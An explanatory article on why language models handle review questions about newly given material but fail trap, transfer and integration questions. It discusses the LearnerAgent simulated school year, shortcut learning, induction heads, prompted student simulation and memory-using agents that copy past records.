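# Why language models answer review questions on recent material but miss questions that require using it

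## What do review, transfer and integration questions each measure?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers that training has adjusted to fit a very large body of writing. People often need a model to handle material that was not in that writing, such as this week's prices, a company's own rules, or worked solutions to a few sample problems. They can check whether it does by asking it questions. Models tend to do well when a question stays close to the material, but the same model may fail when a question changes a detail or requires combining two pieces of the material. Much of the research concerns which changes cause failures.

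A review question asks directly for what the material taught, in much the same form. A transfer question requires the model to apply a rule from the material to a case the material did not show. An integration question cannot be answered from any single lesson, so the model must combine several lessons, or combine new material with older knowledge.

### How new material reaches a model

Recent material is whatever a model has just received to learn from. A user can put it in the prompt, software can save it in an agent memory (a store outside the model) and retrieve it later, or a developer can fine-tune the model on it, which changes the model's weights.

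*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) sorts such techniques by which part of a formula they change. A model draws its output X from the probability distribution P(X | θ, C), where θ is the weights and any other part that lasting training has changed, and C is the context, all the text the model can read when it produces an answer. Fine-tuning changes θ. A prompt changes only C, and so does agent memory, since its notes have no effect until software copies them back into the context.

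Material in a prompt lasts only as long as the conversation and does not change the model's weights. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey comparing human and machine memory, likens the context to working memory and recommends using it for immediate instructions rather than long-term storage.

An agent's memory usually outlasts the session. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that people can often inspect this memory, and that its entries can be revised, merged or deleted one at a time. The model itself stays the same. Voyager, an agent that saves its skills as code, still relies on its original model to combine them in new ways. The memory also helps only if a search finds the right entry, and *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) warns that outdated and low-quality entries come to dominate searches as the memory grows.

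After fine-tuning, the material can affect answers even when the context contains no text about it. However, it is hard to locate in the model, and Han and colleagues note that correcting it may take another round of editing or training. Training on new data can also overwrite old behaviour, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes the damage as proportional to how far the new training moves the model. *Position* (2026) proposes a modular memory in which experience first enters the context, then collects in a long-term store, and gradually passes into the weights.

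The same review question can measure different things depending on how the model gets the lesson. If the lesson is in the context, the question tests little more than whether the model can locate a sentence. If the lesson is in an agent's memory, the question also tests the memory search. If the model was fine-tuned on the lesson, it has no text to look up, so a correct answer is evidence that training stored the fact.

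### One lesson, four questions

In an invented lesson, a permit costs 40 marks, and residents under 20 pay half. The lesson comes with a practice item in which Ben, a resident aged 30, applies for a permit and pays 40 marks. In an earlier lesson, one mark is worth 3 crowns.

| Type | Question | Correct answer | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | What is the standard price of a permit? | 40 marks | Finding or recalling a stated fact |
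| Transfer, fresh wording | A family living in the town wants a permit for its 12-year-old. What will the office charge? | 20 marks | Applying the rule for under-20s |
| Transfer, trap | Ana, a resident aged 19, applies for a permit. How much does she pay? | 20 marks | Applying the rule when Ben's near-identical item suggests 40 |
| Integration | How many crowns does Ana pay? | 60 crowns | Applying the rule and the exchange rate from the earlier lesson |

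The review question is the weakest evidence of the four, because a model could answer it correctly and still be unable to price a single permit for a teenager. Education researchers have found the same problem in students. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) defines transfer as the ability to extend what one has learned in one context to new contexts, and observes that two kinds of teaching can look equally good on a memory test and very different on a transfer test. In one experiment it cites, from 1908, two groups of children threw darts at a target under 12 inches of water. One group had heard an explanation of refraction, the bending of light that makes the target appear somewhere it isn't. Both groups did equally well. When the experimenters moved the target to 4 inches, the children who had heard the explanation did much better.

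Integration questions have a close counterpart in memory research. *Support for learning under naturalistic conditions* tested visitors to virtual museum exhibits on facts the exhibits stated, on inferences from those facts, and on new facts that visitors could derive only by combining what they had learned. In a typical item from *Neural substrates of knowledge integration*, participants read that cyanide is found in pips and, a few sentences later, that apple seeds are called pips. The new fact to be derived is that apple seeds contain cyanide.

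A question like that is useful only if answering it requires both facts. *Delta-modulated cortical alpha oscillations support new knowledge generation through memory integration* started with 30 such pairs and dropped one from its analysis because, in earlier testing, people had derived the new fact just as well without seeing both facts in the pair. The permit question avoids this problem because nobody can know the exchange rate of an invented currency without the lesson that gives it.

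Recording its wrong answers, instead of only marking them wrong, shows which step failed. A model that replies 120 crowns has used the exchange rate correctly but started from the wrong price, while one that replies 20 has priced the permit correctly but left out the conversion.

*Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated school year of English grammar with monthly tests. Each test had 15 review questions for short-term retention, 15 trap questions for "deep understanding and transfer learning", and 20 integration questions for cumulative proficiency. The last two descriptions slightly overstate what the questions measure. An integration question may draw on any earlier month and still need only one lesson to answer, and the trap questions measure transfer under one particular, rather unfavorable condition.

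### The extra cue in a trap question

A trap question resembles an earlier question but has a different answer. Ana's item requires the under-20 rule, as the item about the 12-year-old does, but a model can also miss it by repeating the answer to the almost identical earlier question. A model that answers 40 for Ana may therefore still be able to apply the discount, and the freshly worded item tests whether it can.

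People show the same vulnerability. In experiments that the National Research Council describes, Luchins and Luchins gave participants three jars of different sizes and asked them to measure out a set amount of water. One group first solved five problems that all yielded to the same roundabout procedure: fill the second jar, pour off the first jar once and the third jar twice. Then came problems with a much shorter solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units, for instance, 20 units is just 23 minus 3. Among adults who had done the five practice problems, 74 percent stuck with the roundabout procedure. Every adult in a control group that had skipped them took the short way. Subtraction was clearly not the difficulty. The practice had got in the way, which psychologists call negative transfer. (The old procedure did still give the right amount of water, only less directly, so the trap was milder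 than Ana's.)

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparable check on language models, using famous puzzles with a few characters edited to make the answer obvious. In one original puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, but proving this takes some thought. If the island starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they clearly can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. For 64 of these trivial problems, the researchers also wrote a version with the same logic in an unfamiliar setting, such as football fans in place of chameleons.

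All nine models in this comparison scored higher on the unfamiliar version of the problems. The gains ranged from 5 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 (75 to 80 percent) to 19 for GPT-4o (33 to 52 percent). Familiar wording therefore caused some of the failures, but not all of them, since GPT-4o still missed nearly half the problems after the wording changed. The familiar puzzles came from the models' original training data, so the result applies only by analogy to a lesson the model has just been given.

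### Shortcut learning

Trap questions are built to catch shortcuts, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines as decision rules that score well on the usual tests but stop working under harder conditions. The paper's example is a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures perfectly: go by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. The network learns to go by position. It does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the experimenters move the shapes around.

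An ordinary test set could not have revealed this, because it comes from the same source as the training set and contains the same regularity. The permit lesson has a similar problem. For a question in Ben's wording about a resident aged 45, the answer is 40 whether the model applies the rule or copies Ben's answer. Only a question on which the two methods give different answers can show which one the model used. Geirhos and colleagues list such tests under "cue conflict". One example from image recognition is a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant.

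*Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviews early examples of shortcut learning, mostly in models with under a billion weights, which is tiny by later standards. One common task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Models tended to answer "contradiction" whenever a word like "never" or "no" appeared. In reading tests, they tended to match words between the question and the passage. The accuracy of BERT, a widely used model of that period, fell by more than 20 percent on test data that broke the usual patterns.

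In the stars and moons example, nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is what counts, and Geirhos and colleagues say the network could not have inferred it. The permit lesson, however, states its rule in words, so a model that charges Ana 40 marks has the information it needs but does not use it. When the lesson is in the context, no weights have changed, so the model hasn't literally learned a shortcut from it. "Shortcut reliance" is therefore a safer term for answering from a cue that usually goes with the right answer, such as similar wording, instead of from the rule that makes it right.

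Even that is a diagnosis, and one wrong answer is rarely enough to confirm it. Ana's 40 is a reused-answer error by definition because it matches Ben's answer. But 40 is also the standard price, so a model that overlooked the discount would produce the same number without reusing Ben's answer.

### Surface learning, deep learning and performance

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from research on students. In *Approaches to Learning*, Marton and Säljö describe an experiment they first published in 1976. Thirty students read a newspaper article on university reform, knowing that questions would follow, and then described what it said and how they had read it. Some had tried to memorise the text, while others had looked for the author's point. Of the 14 students whom the researchers classed as surface readers, 13 missed the structure of the argument, while all nine deep readers grasped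 it. The other seven accounts were too unclear to classify.

The split is striking, but the researchers acknowledge that they had been looking for differences in reading that would match the differences in understanding. Later studies assessed reading and understanding independently of each other and found the same link. The phrase "surface and deep approaches" also came later. According to *Approaches to Learning or Levels of Processing*, the 1976 article described levels of processing in a reading experiment and did not discuss students' everyday study.

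In a follow-up experiment by Säljö, forty students read chapters of a textbook. After each chapter, half of them answered questions about names, figures and lists, and the other half answered questions about the reasoning. The first group adapted by reading for surface detail. In the second group, only about half responded by reading for understanding; the rest learned to produce the summaries they expected to have to write.

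The word "surface" needs some care when Yuan and colleagues apply it to language models, because Marton and Säljö used it to describe what students said they were trying to do. Testing a model yields only scores, so "superficial mastery" means only that a model scores high on review questions and much lower on transfer or integration questions about the same material.

Psychologists also distinguish learning from performance. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, reserve "learning" for relatively permanent changes that support long-term retention and transfer. "Performance" is what an observer can measure during the lesson or right after it. Each can change without the other. Rats that wandered a maze for ten days without reward seemed to be learning nothing, but when food appeared on the eleventh day, their errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats that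 had received food all along. Practising one thing over and over tends to improve performance on the day but lead to worse retention than spreading the practice out.

By this standard, a review question asked straight after a lesson measures performance. For people, the usual remedy is to wait and test again. Waiting makes no difference for a model that has the permit lesson in its context, because it can read the text just as well next week, so only a transfer or integration question can add information. With an agent memory, newer entries can crowd out the right one during a delay. After fine-tuning, time alone changes nothing, but further training might, so a review question about the 40 marks asked after that training tests retention.

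## What did a simulated year of lessons find?

Yuan and colleagues ran a simulated school year with review, trap and integration questions in the same monthly exams, so results on the three types can be compared directly. In their system, LearnerAgent, one language model teaches English grammar to four others for twelve simulated months. The teacher is Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model with 72 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. The learners all run on a version with 7 billion weights, and at the start they differ only in the personas the researchers wrote for them.

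The deep learner is a curious student who wants to understand, the surface learner cares about marks, and the lazy learner wants to get by with as little work as possible. The fourth learner's persona is a single line that says it is Dana, a high school senior preparing for an English exam. The researchers use this learner to see how the model behaves by default.

In the first three weeks of each month, the teacher presents a topic, the learners write notes and answer 20 practice questions a week, and the teacher explains the answers. The learners can then summarise their notes and reflect on their mistakes, or take a break. In the fourth week, they can review once more before taking the monthly exam. Afterwards, learners who gave different answers to a question debate it. The learners also take a 100-question exam at the start and end of the year.

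Most of the material comes from textbooks and past papers for the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote the trap questions as variants of the practice questions, and the researchers checked and filtered the results.

### What the learners had in front of them

The learners' weights stay the same all year, so anything a learner has picked up by December exists only as text in its agent memory. The memory holds the last three exchanges of the current conversation and a long-term store of summaries, exam answers, reflections, debate records and scores. Before each monthly exam, the software retrieves the entries it treats as relevant and places them in the prompt ahead of the questions.

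Yuan and colleagues list summaries, reflections, relevant past exam answers and teacher feedback among these entries, but the exam prompt in their appendix has only two labelled slots for them, one for learned knowledge and one for learning reflections. Past answers may be included in one of these slots, but the prompt doesn't make this clear. A learner with the old answer in its context can copy it, while a learner without it could repeat the answer only from its notes or by coincidence.

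The paper works through one trap question in detail. The correct answer to the practice question was "broken", and the correct answer to the trap question was "breaking". An invented pair with the same answers shows how small such a change can be:

- With the window ___ (break), nobody could sleep.
- With the waves ___ (break) over the harbour wall, nobody could sleep.

The first sentence needs the past participle, "broken", because something has broken the window. The second needs "breaking" because the waves are doing the breaking. A learner that relies on the sentence's structure will write "broken" both times. In the experiment, the deep learner answered "breaking" for the second sentence, while the other three answered "broken" again.

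As with Ana's 40 marks, the match does not prove reuse, because "broken" is one of only a few forms of "break" that could plausibly fill the gap. The paper does not count how many wrong trap answers matched the earlier ones, so this item is its main direct evidence of reuse.

The monthly exam gave the learners a chance to notice the change because it required them to write their reasoning before the answer, while the weekly exercises put the answer first. But their explanations were short. In a second run of the experiment, on a different model, even the learner with the longest explanations averaged about 60 tokens (word fragments) per explanation.

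### Scores by question type

That second run used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, for the learners. The paper plots accuracy month by month and describes the order of the learners in words:

| Questions | Learners on Qwen-2.5-7B | Learners on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Surface best, lazy worst | Deep best, persona-free worst |
| Trap | Deep best, surface and persona-free worst | Deep did well, surface and persona-free worst |
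| Integration | All close together, with persona-free first or second | Persona-free best, deep second |
| All combined | Surface and lazy worst in most months | Deep best, surface worst |

With Qwen, the surface learner scored much as its persona would suggest, with the best results on review questions and some of the worst on trap questions. The persona-free learner was nearly as bad on trap questions but did well on integration questions. The paper is inconsistent about its rank on integration questions, first giving it the highest average of the four learners and later placing it second to the deep learner. All four scored similarly on these questions, so the order probably means little.

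The Llama results fit this pattern less well. The surface learner no longer led on review questions, and the persona-free learner came last on them but still led on integration questions. By rank at least, the persona-free learner's results look more like the opposite of superficial mastery. Yuan and colleagues still conclude that the core patterns are robust across models. This holds for the trap questions, where the surface and persona-free learners struggled most on both models.

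The lazy learner also beat both of them on trap questions, twice. This is odd, because it was instructed to reuse memorised methods on similar questions. It may have done better because it chose to rest more often (24.1 percent of the time with Llama) and so had fewer notes in memory that could mislead it. The experiment did not test this, and the difference may just be noise.

### Is the base model a "diligent but brittle surface learner"?

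Yuan and colleagues describe the persona-free learner, and by extension the underlying model, as diligent because it usually chose to study and gave reasonably detailed answers, and brittle because of its trap scores.

The gap between the deep learner and the surface learner is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers instructed the surface learner to apply old solutions to similar questions "instead of analyzing them again" and the deep learner to analyse such questions afresh, then tested both on questions where the old solution is wrong. The gap mostly shows that a small model can follow an instruction about how to treat similar questions. The persona-free learner's low score is more informative because that learner had no such instruction.

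But that score has at least two possible causes. Gemini had instructions to write questions that would create "memory traps", with similar wording and a different correct answer. The persona-free learner may have missed them because it reused old answers, as intended, or because they were harder than the textbook questions in the rest of the exam. Freshly worded counterparts to the traps, like the permit question about a 12-year-old, would have helped to separate the two causes, but the exams had none. Giving the trap questions to the same model with an empty memory would also have helped.

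Prior knowledge is another problem. Both models had processed an enormous amount of English before their first lesson, quite possibly including some of the Gaokao material, which the researchers collected from a public website. The models may therefore have been able to answer review questions correctly without the lesson. The same is true of integration questions, which could explain why all four learners did well on them. A language model can learn how to use past participles in training, unlike the exchange rate in the permit lesson.

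Comparing the exams at the start and end of the year should help here, because the first shows what the learners could do before any teaching. With Qwen, every learner except the lazy one improved. However, both exams used the same 100 questions, and the memory stores exam answers, so some of the improvement could come from having seen the questions before. It is hard to tell whether this raised or lowered the final scores, since a learner that retrieved its old answers without corrections would tend to repeat its old mistakes.

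At least one exam question also has a doubtful answer key. The sentence to complete is about a successful businessman who says that ___ he thinks about the troubles in life, he thinks about a little girl who once taught him a lesson. The key accepts "whenever" and rejects "when", although most English speakers would accept either. In the paper's sample debate, the deep learner persuades the surface learner to change "when" to "whenever", and the researchers present this as a success for better reasoning.

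The debates also provide part of the evidence that the persona-free learner is shallow, but this evidence is weak. When a learner was wrong and its opponent was right, the persona-free learner switched to the correct answer 19.1 percent of the time and the deep learner 19.2 percent. The paper calls the first figure relatively low and the second high. The persona-free learner kept a correct answer under challenge somewhat less often than the deep learner (90.9 percent against 98.4), but it won more debates than the surface or lazy learner.

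Yuan and colleagues add that the persona-free learner was overconfident, because its rating of its own ability rose steadily until it matched the deep learner's. Each time they asked for a new rating, they showed the learner its earlier ratings and everyone's exam scores. Those scores were generally rising, so some increase was reasonable. They also conclude that inflated confidence held back learning, but they didn't test this by varying confidence in an experiment.

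Finally, the experiment covers two small models from 2024. Malek and colleagues found that familiar wording in edited puzzles hurt the stronger o3 much less than GPT-4o, so a finding about a model with 7 billion weights may not carry over to much more capable ones.

### How much of this could be chance?

Each monthly exam had only 15 trap questions, so the monthly scores are very noisy. If a learner's true accuracy is p and it answers n questions, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

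1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

At 50 percent accuracy, a score based on 15 questions has a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. A learner that would get half of all such questions right could easily score 5 out of 15 one month and 10 out of 15 the next without having learned anything. The paper describes monthly scores that varied considerably, and sampling error alone could produce much of that variation.

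The whole year had 180 trap questions, which reduces the margin of error to about 7 points. Comparing one learner's review score with its trap score involves two sets of 180 questions, each with its own error, so the margin for the difference is about 10 points. Comparisons between two learners can be more precise because both answered the same questions. The gain in precision depends on how often they missed the same ones.

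The researchers ran each configuration three times, which averages out some of the randomness in the models' answers. But the questions were the same each time, so the runs do not amount to 540 separate trap questions. These limits would not explain away a large and consistent gap on trap questions, but they probably make a ranking of four learners with similar integration scores unreliable.

### Can a prompted model play a student?

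We can learn about students from the deep, surface and lazy learners only if a prompt can make a language model behave like a student. Most of the 2026 research on this question found that prompts do this badly, and that simulated students usually fail by showing more knowledge than real students would.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind LearnerAgent, call this the competence paradox in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*. They argue that a model cannot "unknow" what it has learned, so its knowledge still shapes its answers when it plays a novice. Their paper is theoretical and includes no experiments. They ask developers to specify what a simulated student knows, what causes its errors and how both change over time, and they grade systems from E0, where none of this is specified, to E4, where data from real learners determines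 it. LearnerAgent's surface persona would rank low on this scale because it describes motives and study habits but names no grammar rule the student has yet to master.

Experiments have found much the same problem. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared seven existing ways of simulating students with different levels of mastery. With all seven, the simulated students answered between 86.5 and 100 percent of questions correctly, whatever their intended level. The researchers got a range of 44.1 to 85.2 percent by having a program decide whether the student gets each question right, using a probability of mastery for each piece of knowledge. The language model only writes an explanation to match.

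LearnerAgent uses a single model for all its students. In *One LLM Does Not Simulate All Students*, Que, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify this as a source of bias, because strong models overestimate weak students and weak models underestimate strong ones. They argue that adding memory and reflection does not remove the problem, because the underlying model still has the same abilities. They recommend choosing each student's model by how closely its abilities match the student's. Qi Liu is the corresponding author of both this paper and the LearnerAgent paper.

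Even when a simulated student makes mistakes, they are rarely the ones a real student would make. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) compared simulated replies with what middle school students had written to their maths tutors. When the real student had made an error, GPT-4.1, told simply to act like a student, reproduced it about 2 percent of the time. Giving the model a summary of how the student behaved in that same conversation raised the figure to only about 19 percent.

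A further test is whether a simulated student can hold on to a mistaken belief. Take a child who works out 82 − 25 as 63 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. An explanation of borrowing should help this child more than a comment about some other error, or a bare statement that the answer is wrong. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, turned this into a score:

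selective flip score = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

F_T is the share of cases in which the simulated student switches to the correct answer after feedback on its actual misconception. F_M is the share after feedback on a different misconception, and F_G is the share after feedback that only says the answer is wrong. A score near zero means the content of the feedback made little difference.

All seven models scored close to zero with prompts alone. On one set of arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B, the model from the second LearnerAgent run, switched in 73, 68 and 59 percent of cases, for a score of 0.09. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, switched in more than 90 percent of cases regardless of the feedback. The test was somewhat demanding, because the models received only the student's wrong answer and had to infer the misconception behind it. But when first asked to explain the wrong answer, several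 stronger models gave an explanation that fitted the misconception well, then abandoned it as soon as they got feedback.

LearnerAgent's learners changed their minds far less readily, accepting a classmate's correct answer only about a fifth of the time. They were debating grammar with a peer, and the first option in their instructions was to stick to their view. How readily a simulated student changes its mind evidently depends heavily on the set-up, which is a reason not to treat it as a personality trait.

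Conversation seems to make the problem worse. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) collected cases in which simulated primary school pupils had shown knowledge they were not supposed to have, then gave the teacher's last question to several models. In the subtraction lessons, GPT-5.3-chat made the same kind of slip 61.7 percent of the time when given only the question, and between 70 and 90 percent when also given some version of the earlier conversation. A model had already failed in each of these cases, so the percentages do not show how common such slips are overall. More capable models generally did better in this study, but were less selective in the experiments by Do and colleagues. Asking a model to reason more did not reliably help in either study.

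*Simulating Students’ Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* offers some evidence on the other side. Experts who did not know the source of each error found the simulated errors functionally indistinguishable from those of real students. But some models matched actual student submissions more closely than others, and the simulated errors were less realistic on the problems that students struggled with most. It is also easier to simulate a believable error than a student who makes the same kinds of error all year.

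Training on suitable examples works better than prompting. Do and colleagues used it to raise a 4-billion-weight model's selective flip score on the arithmetic problems by 0.555. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate simulator for each of 60 real learners. The simulators scored 0.51 at predicting a chess player's own moves, while prompted GPT-5.4 scored 0.23. They also scored higher in second-language English writing, the subject closest to LearnerAgent's grammar course.

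LearnerAgent's personas are not based on records of real students. Its finding that only the deep learner achieved lasting growth therefore describes the effects of a prompt, and may not hold for any real student. This objection applies less to the persona-free learner because it had almost no role to play. Simulated students also tend to be unrealistic because they answer too many questions correctly, which would not explain why this learner did so badly on trap questions.

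## Why do models reuse the answer to a similar question?

Suppose a model wrongly charges Ana 40 marks because Ben paid 40. Her question resembles the stored one about Ben, so Ben's item influences the new answer, either because memory software retrieves it or because the model gives it weight when it is already in the context. The model then copies either the answer or only the method from Ben's item, despite Ana's age, the one condition that has changed.

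Memory software usually converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieves the entries whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the new question's. This is useful most of the time. Ben's item will rank first for Ana's question, and it should, since a worked permit problem is relevant to another permit problem. But the similarity score reflects the whole text, while the correct answer can depend on a single number in it.

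### Copying circuits

Most modern language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier parts of the text to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) is the standard early study of a kind of head that copies, called an induction head. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely as the next token. For example, if the text contains "the permit costs 40" and later repeats "the permit costs", the model will tend to produce "40".

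Researchers find these heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. The model can't predict the first half, but it can predict all of the second by copying the first. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights. Models with a dedicated copying component had only four and copied better, so the number of these heads is a poor guide to how well a model copies.

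Researchers test whether the heads cause the copying by switching them off, which is called ablation. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) did this in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Disabling a group of thirty heads that included the induction heads removed 94.7 percent of the model's benefit from the repetition, while disabling comparable random groups typically removed about 2 percent. The five heads that the repetition test identifies accounted for only 60.8 percent. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) disabled only the strongest induction head in several small models. Copying became clearly worse in three of them but only slightly worse in the GPT-2 family, and disabling the other main component of the same layer impaired copying as much or more.

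In these tests, copying gives the right answer and the match is exact, neither of which is true of Ana's question. An induction head could promote "40" because the words just before the answer are the same in both items, but it could just as easily promote the answer to any other item where those words come before the answer. To reuse Ben's answer in particular, the model has to match the questions more loosely, by content.

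Some attention heads do work more abstractly. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) separates heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy concepts. Disabling the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B did not affect the model's ability to supply synonyms, although it was not very good at this to begin with. The closest parallel to reusing a method rather than an answer comes from *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which gave models examples of addition in which every answer was one too high. The models did the ordinary sum first, and then certain heads carried over the extra step from the examples.

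In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) provide the best causal evidence on wrong answers. They gave models classification tasks with up to 40 examples and consistently swapped the labels, so that every vegetable might be labeled "sport". With 40 such examples, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, was 28 percentage points less accurate than with correctly labeled ones. It increasingly chose the swapped label over the other wrong ones, so its errors were not random.

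The researchers then read off the answer that each layer would have given. Up to about the middle of GPT-J, accuracy was similar whether the examples in the prompt were correct or incorrect. It diverged in the later layers, and silencing those layers raised accuracy from 37.4 to 47.7 percent when the labels were swapped. Silencing only their attention heads worked almost as well. Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to "false induction heads", which attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and make the model more likely to repeat them. Removing five heads, about 1 percent of the model's heads, closed the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples by an average of 38.9 percent over 14 datasets and hardly affected accuracy when the examples were correct.

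This is not enough to explain the trap questions. The examples were wrong, whereas Ben really did owe 40 marks. Consistently swapped labels could also be read as a new labelling convention, which it would be sensible to follow. Removing the five heads left most of the gap.

Ali, Wolf and Titov (2024), in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning*, come closer in one respect, because they studied models that copy answers from examples instead of learning the pattern. They used an artificial task to find neurons that favour copying over generalising, and removing them improved results on a range of other tasks. This suggests that copying and rule-learning can compete inside a model. But none of these studies disabled heads or neurons while a model was answering a question like Ana's and checked whether its answer changed from 40 to 20, so induction heads are still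 only a plausible part of the explanation for reused answers.

### Shortcuts in prompts and puzzles

In an earlier behavioural test, *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted a shortcut in the prompt. They showed models four labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and added an irrelevant word or sentence (the trigger) to every example with one of the labels. They then added the same trigger to test reviews that deserved the other label. The accuracy of GPT-2 large on one set of film reviews fell from 63.5 to 22.0 percent, much worse than guessing. When the trigger appeared only in the examples, accuracy changed by less than 5 points, so the drop did not come simply from the trigger making the examples harder to understand.

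When the prompt contained eight examples, a trigger in one of them did more damage than a trigger in four.

Tang and colleagues also concluded that larger models rely more on shortcuts. Their GPT-2 comparison supports this only weakly, because the smaller model was already close to guessing and had almost no accuracy to lose. Meta's OPT models are a better test. The version with 13 billion weights lost more accuracy than the one with 1.3 billion in six of eight comparisons, which suggests an uneven trend.

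Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), whose group later built LearnerAgent, tested stronger models with subtler cues in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* They asked models whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, they added an irrelevant truth to the second sentence, such as "and green is not red". This shouldn't affect the answer, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6 to 54.3 percent. Asking the model to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the altered questions to 58.3 percent, or 67.3 percent when the prompt also included worked examples.

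Examples without reasoning often lowered accuracy. One set of sentence pairs included misleading ones that shared words, such as "The guard beside the painters called the police" and "The painters called the police", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. With three ordinary examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's accuracy on these misleading pairs fell from 58.3 to 23.3 percent, but its accuracy on pairs where the second sentence did follow rose from 58.6 to 91.3 percent. The examples seem to have pushed the model towards answering "yes, it follows" regardless of the pair, which is a cruder failure than reusing the answer to a particular similar question.

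In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether models reuse methods by changing the underlying principle of well-known puzzles while keeping most of the wording. In one puzzle, the number of people infected by a virus doubles every day and the whole city is infected after 6 days, so half the city is infected after 5. If the number instead grows by a fixed amount each day, starting from zero, half the city is infected after 3 days, and a model that still answers 5 has reused the method from the original puzzle.

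In another type of puzzle, the original version requires adding two prices. The modified version asks about distances along two routes that share a stretch of road, so adding them counts that stretch twice. Average accuracy over five models fell from 99.1 to 1.5 percent, and the models applied the original method in 95.9 percent of their errors. That share was much lower on the other two types of puzzle, at 52.8 and 51.4 percent. The 95.9 percent is also hard to interpret, because adding the distances is the obvious mistake for anyone who overlooks the shared road, whether or not they know the original puzzle. People also found the modified version harder, but their accuracy fell by only 14 points.

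Changing only the numbers in a puzzle lowered the accuracy of the five earlier models (from 86.8 to 53.1 percent when all three numbers changed), but it made no significant difference to OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. When the principle changed, however, o1-preview solved only 10.0 percent of the puzzles, and Ma and colleagues found that 82.5 percent of its errors repeated the original problem's answer. The later o3 did much better on the edited puzzles of Malek and colleagues, but those were different puzzles, so the two results don't measure progress precisely. Both results also involve material from training rather than from the prompt.

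### Agents that follow their own records

An agent with a memory provides a more direct test, because researchers can see which record it retrieved. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin et al., 2025) studied three agents that save each task together with what they did. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the retrieved output, which the paper calls the experience-following property. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern.

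Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so even a perfect agent would show this correlation. A second experiment gives stronger evidence that agents reuse old answers. For the driving agent, Xiong and colleagues kept the same retrieved tasks but replaced the agent's stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, so the content of the old answers was influencing the new ones. Mistakes can therefore spread, because an agent that copies a bad record may save the result as another bad record.

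This makes it important to choose what to save:

| Memory policy | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a fixed set of correct records | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Save everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Save only outputs that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Deleting records that had led to poor results when retrieved raised scores further, by about 4 points on both the hospital records and network attack tasks. But this requires judging the results reliably. When a language model judged them, the same deletion rule cut the network agent's accuracy from 60.7 to 53.1 percent.

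Filtering out wrong answers does not solve Ana's problem, because Ben's record would pass the filter. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that records of past successes can lower an agent's success rate on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. An agent based on Qwen2.5-14B completed 72.4 percent of tasks with no retrieved records, but only 20.1 percent with ten relevant records of past successes.

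The old records used an earlier wording for some commands, and the agent copied it. Correcting 19 of 877 lines raised the success rate to 82.1 percent, above the result without records. Shortening the records to about an eighth of their length, with the old wording left in, raised it only to 23.1 percent, so length was not the main problem. This is unusually clean evidence of copying, because the correction changed so little else. The newer gpt-5.4-mini also suffered from the uncorrected records, falling from 78.4 to 59.7 percent. (Facts and values that have been superseded raise further problems, which the next section covers.)

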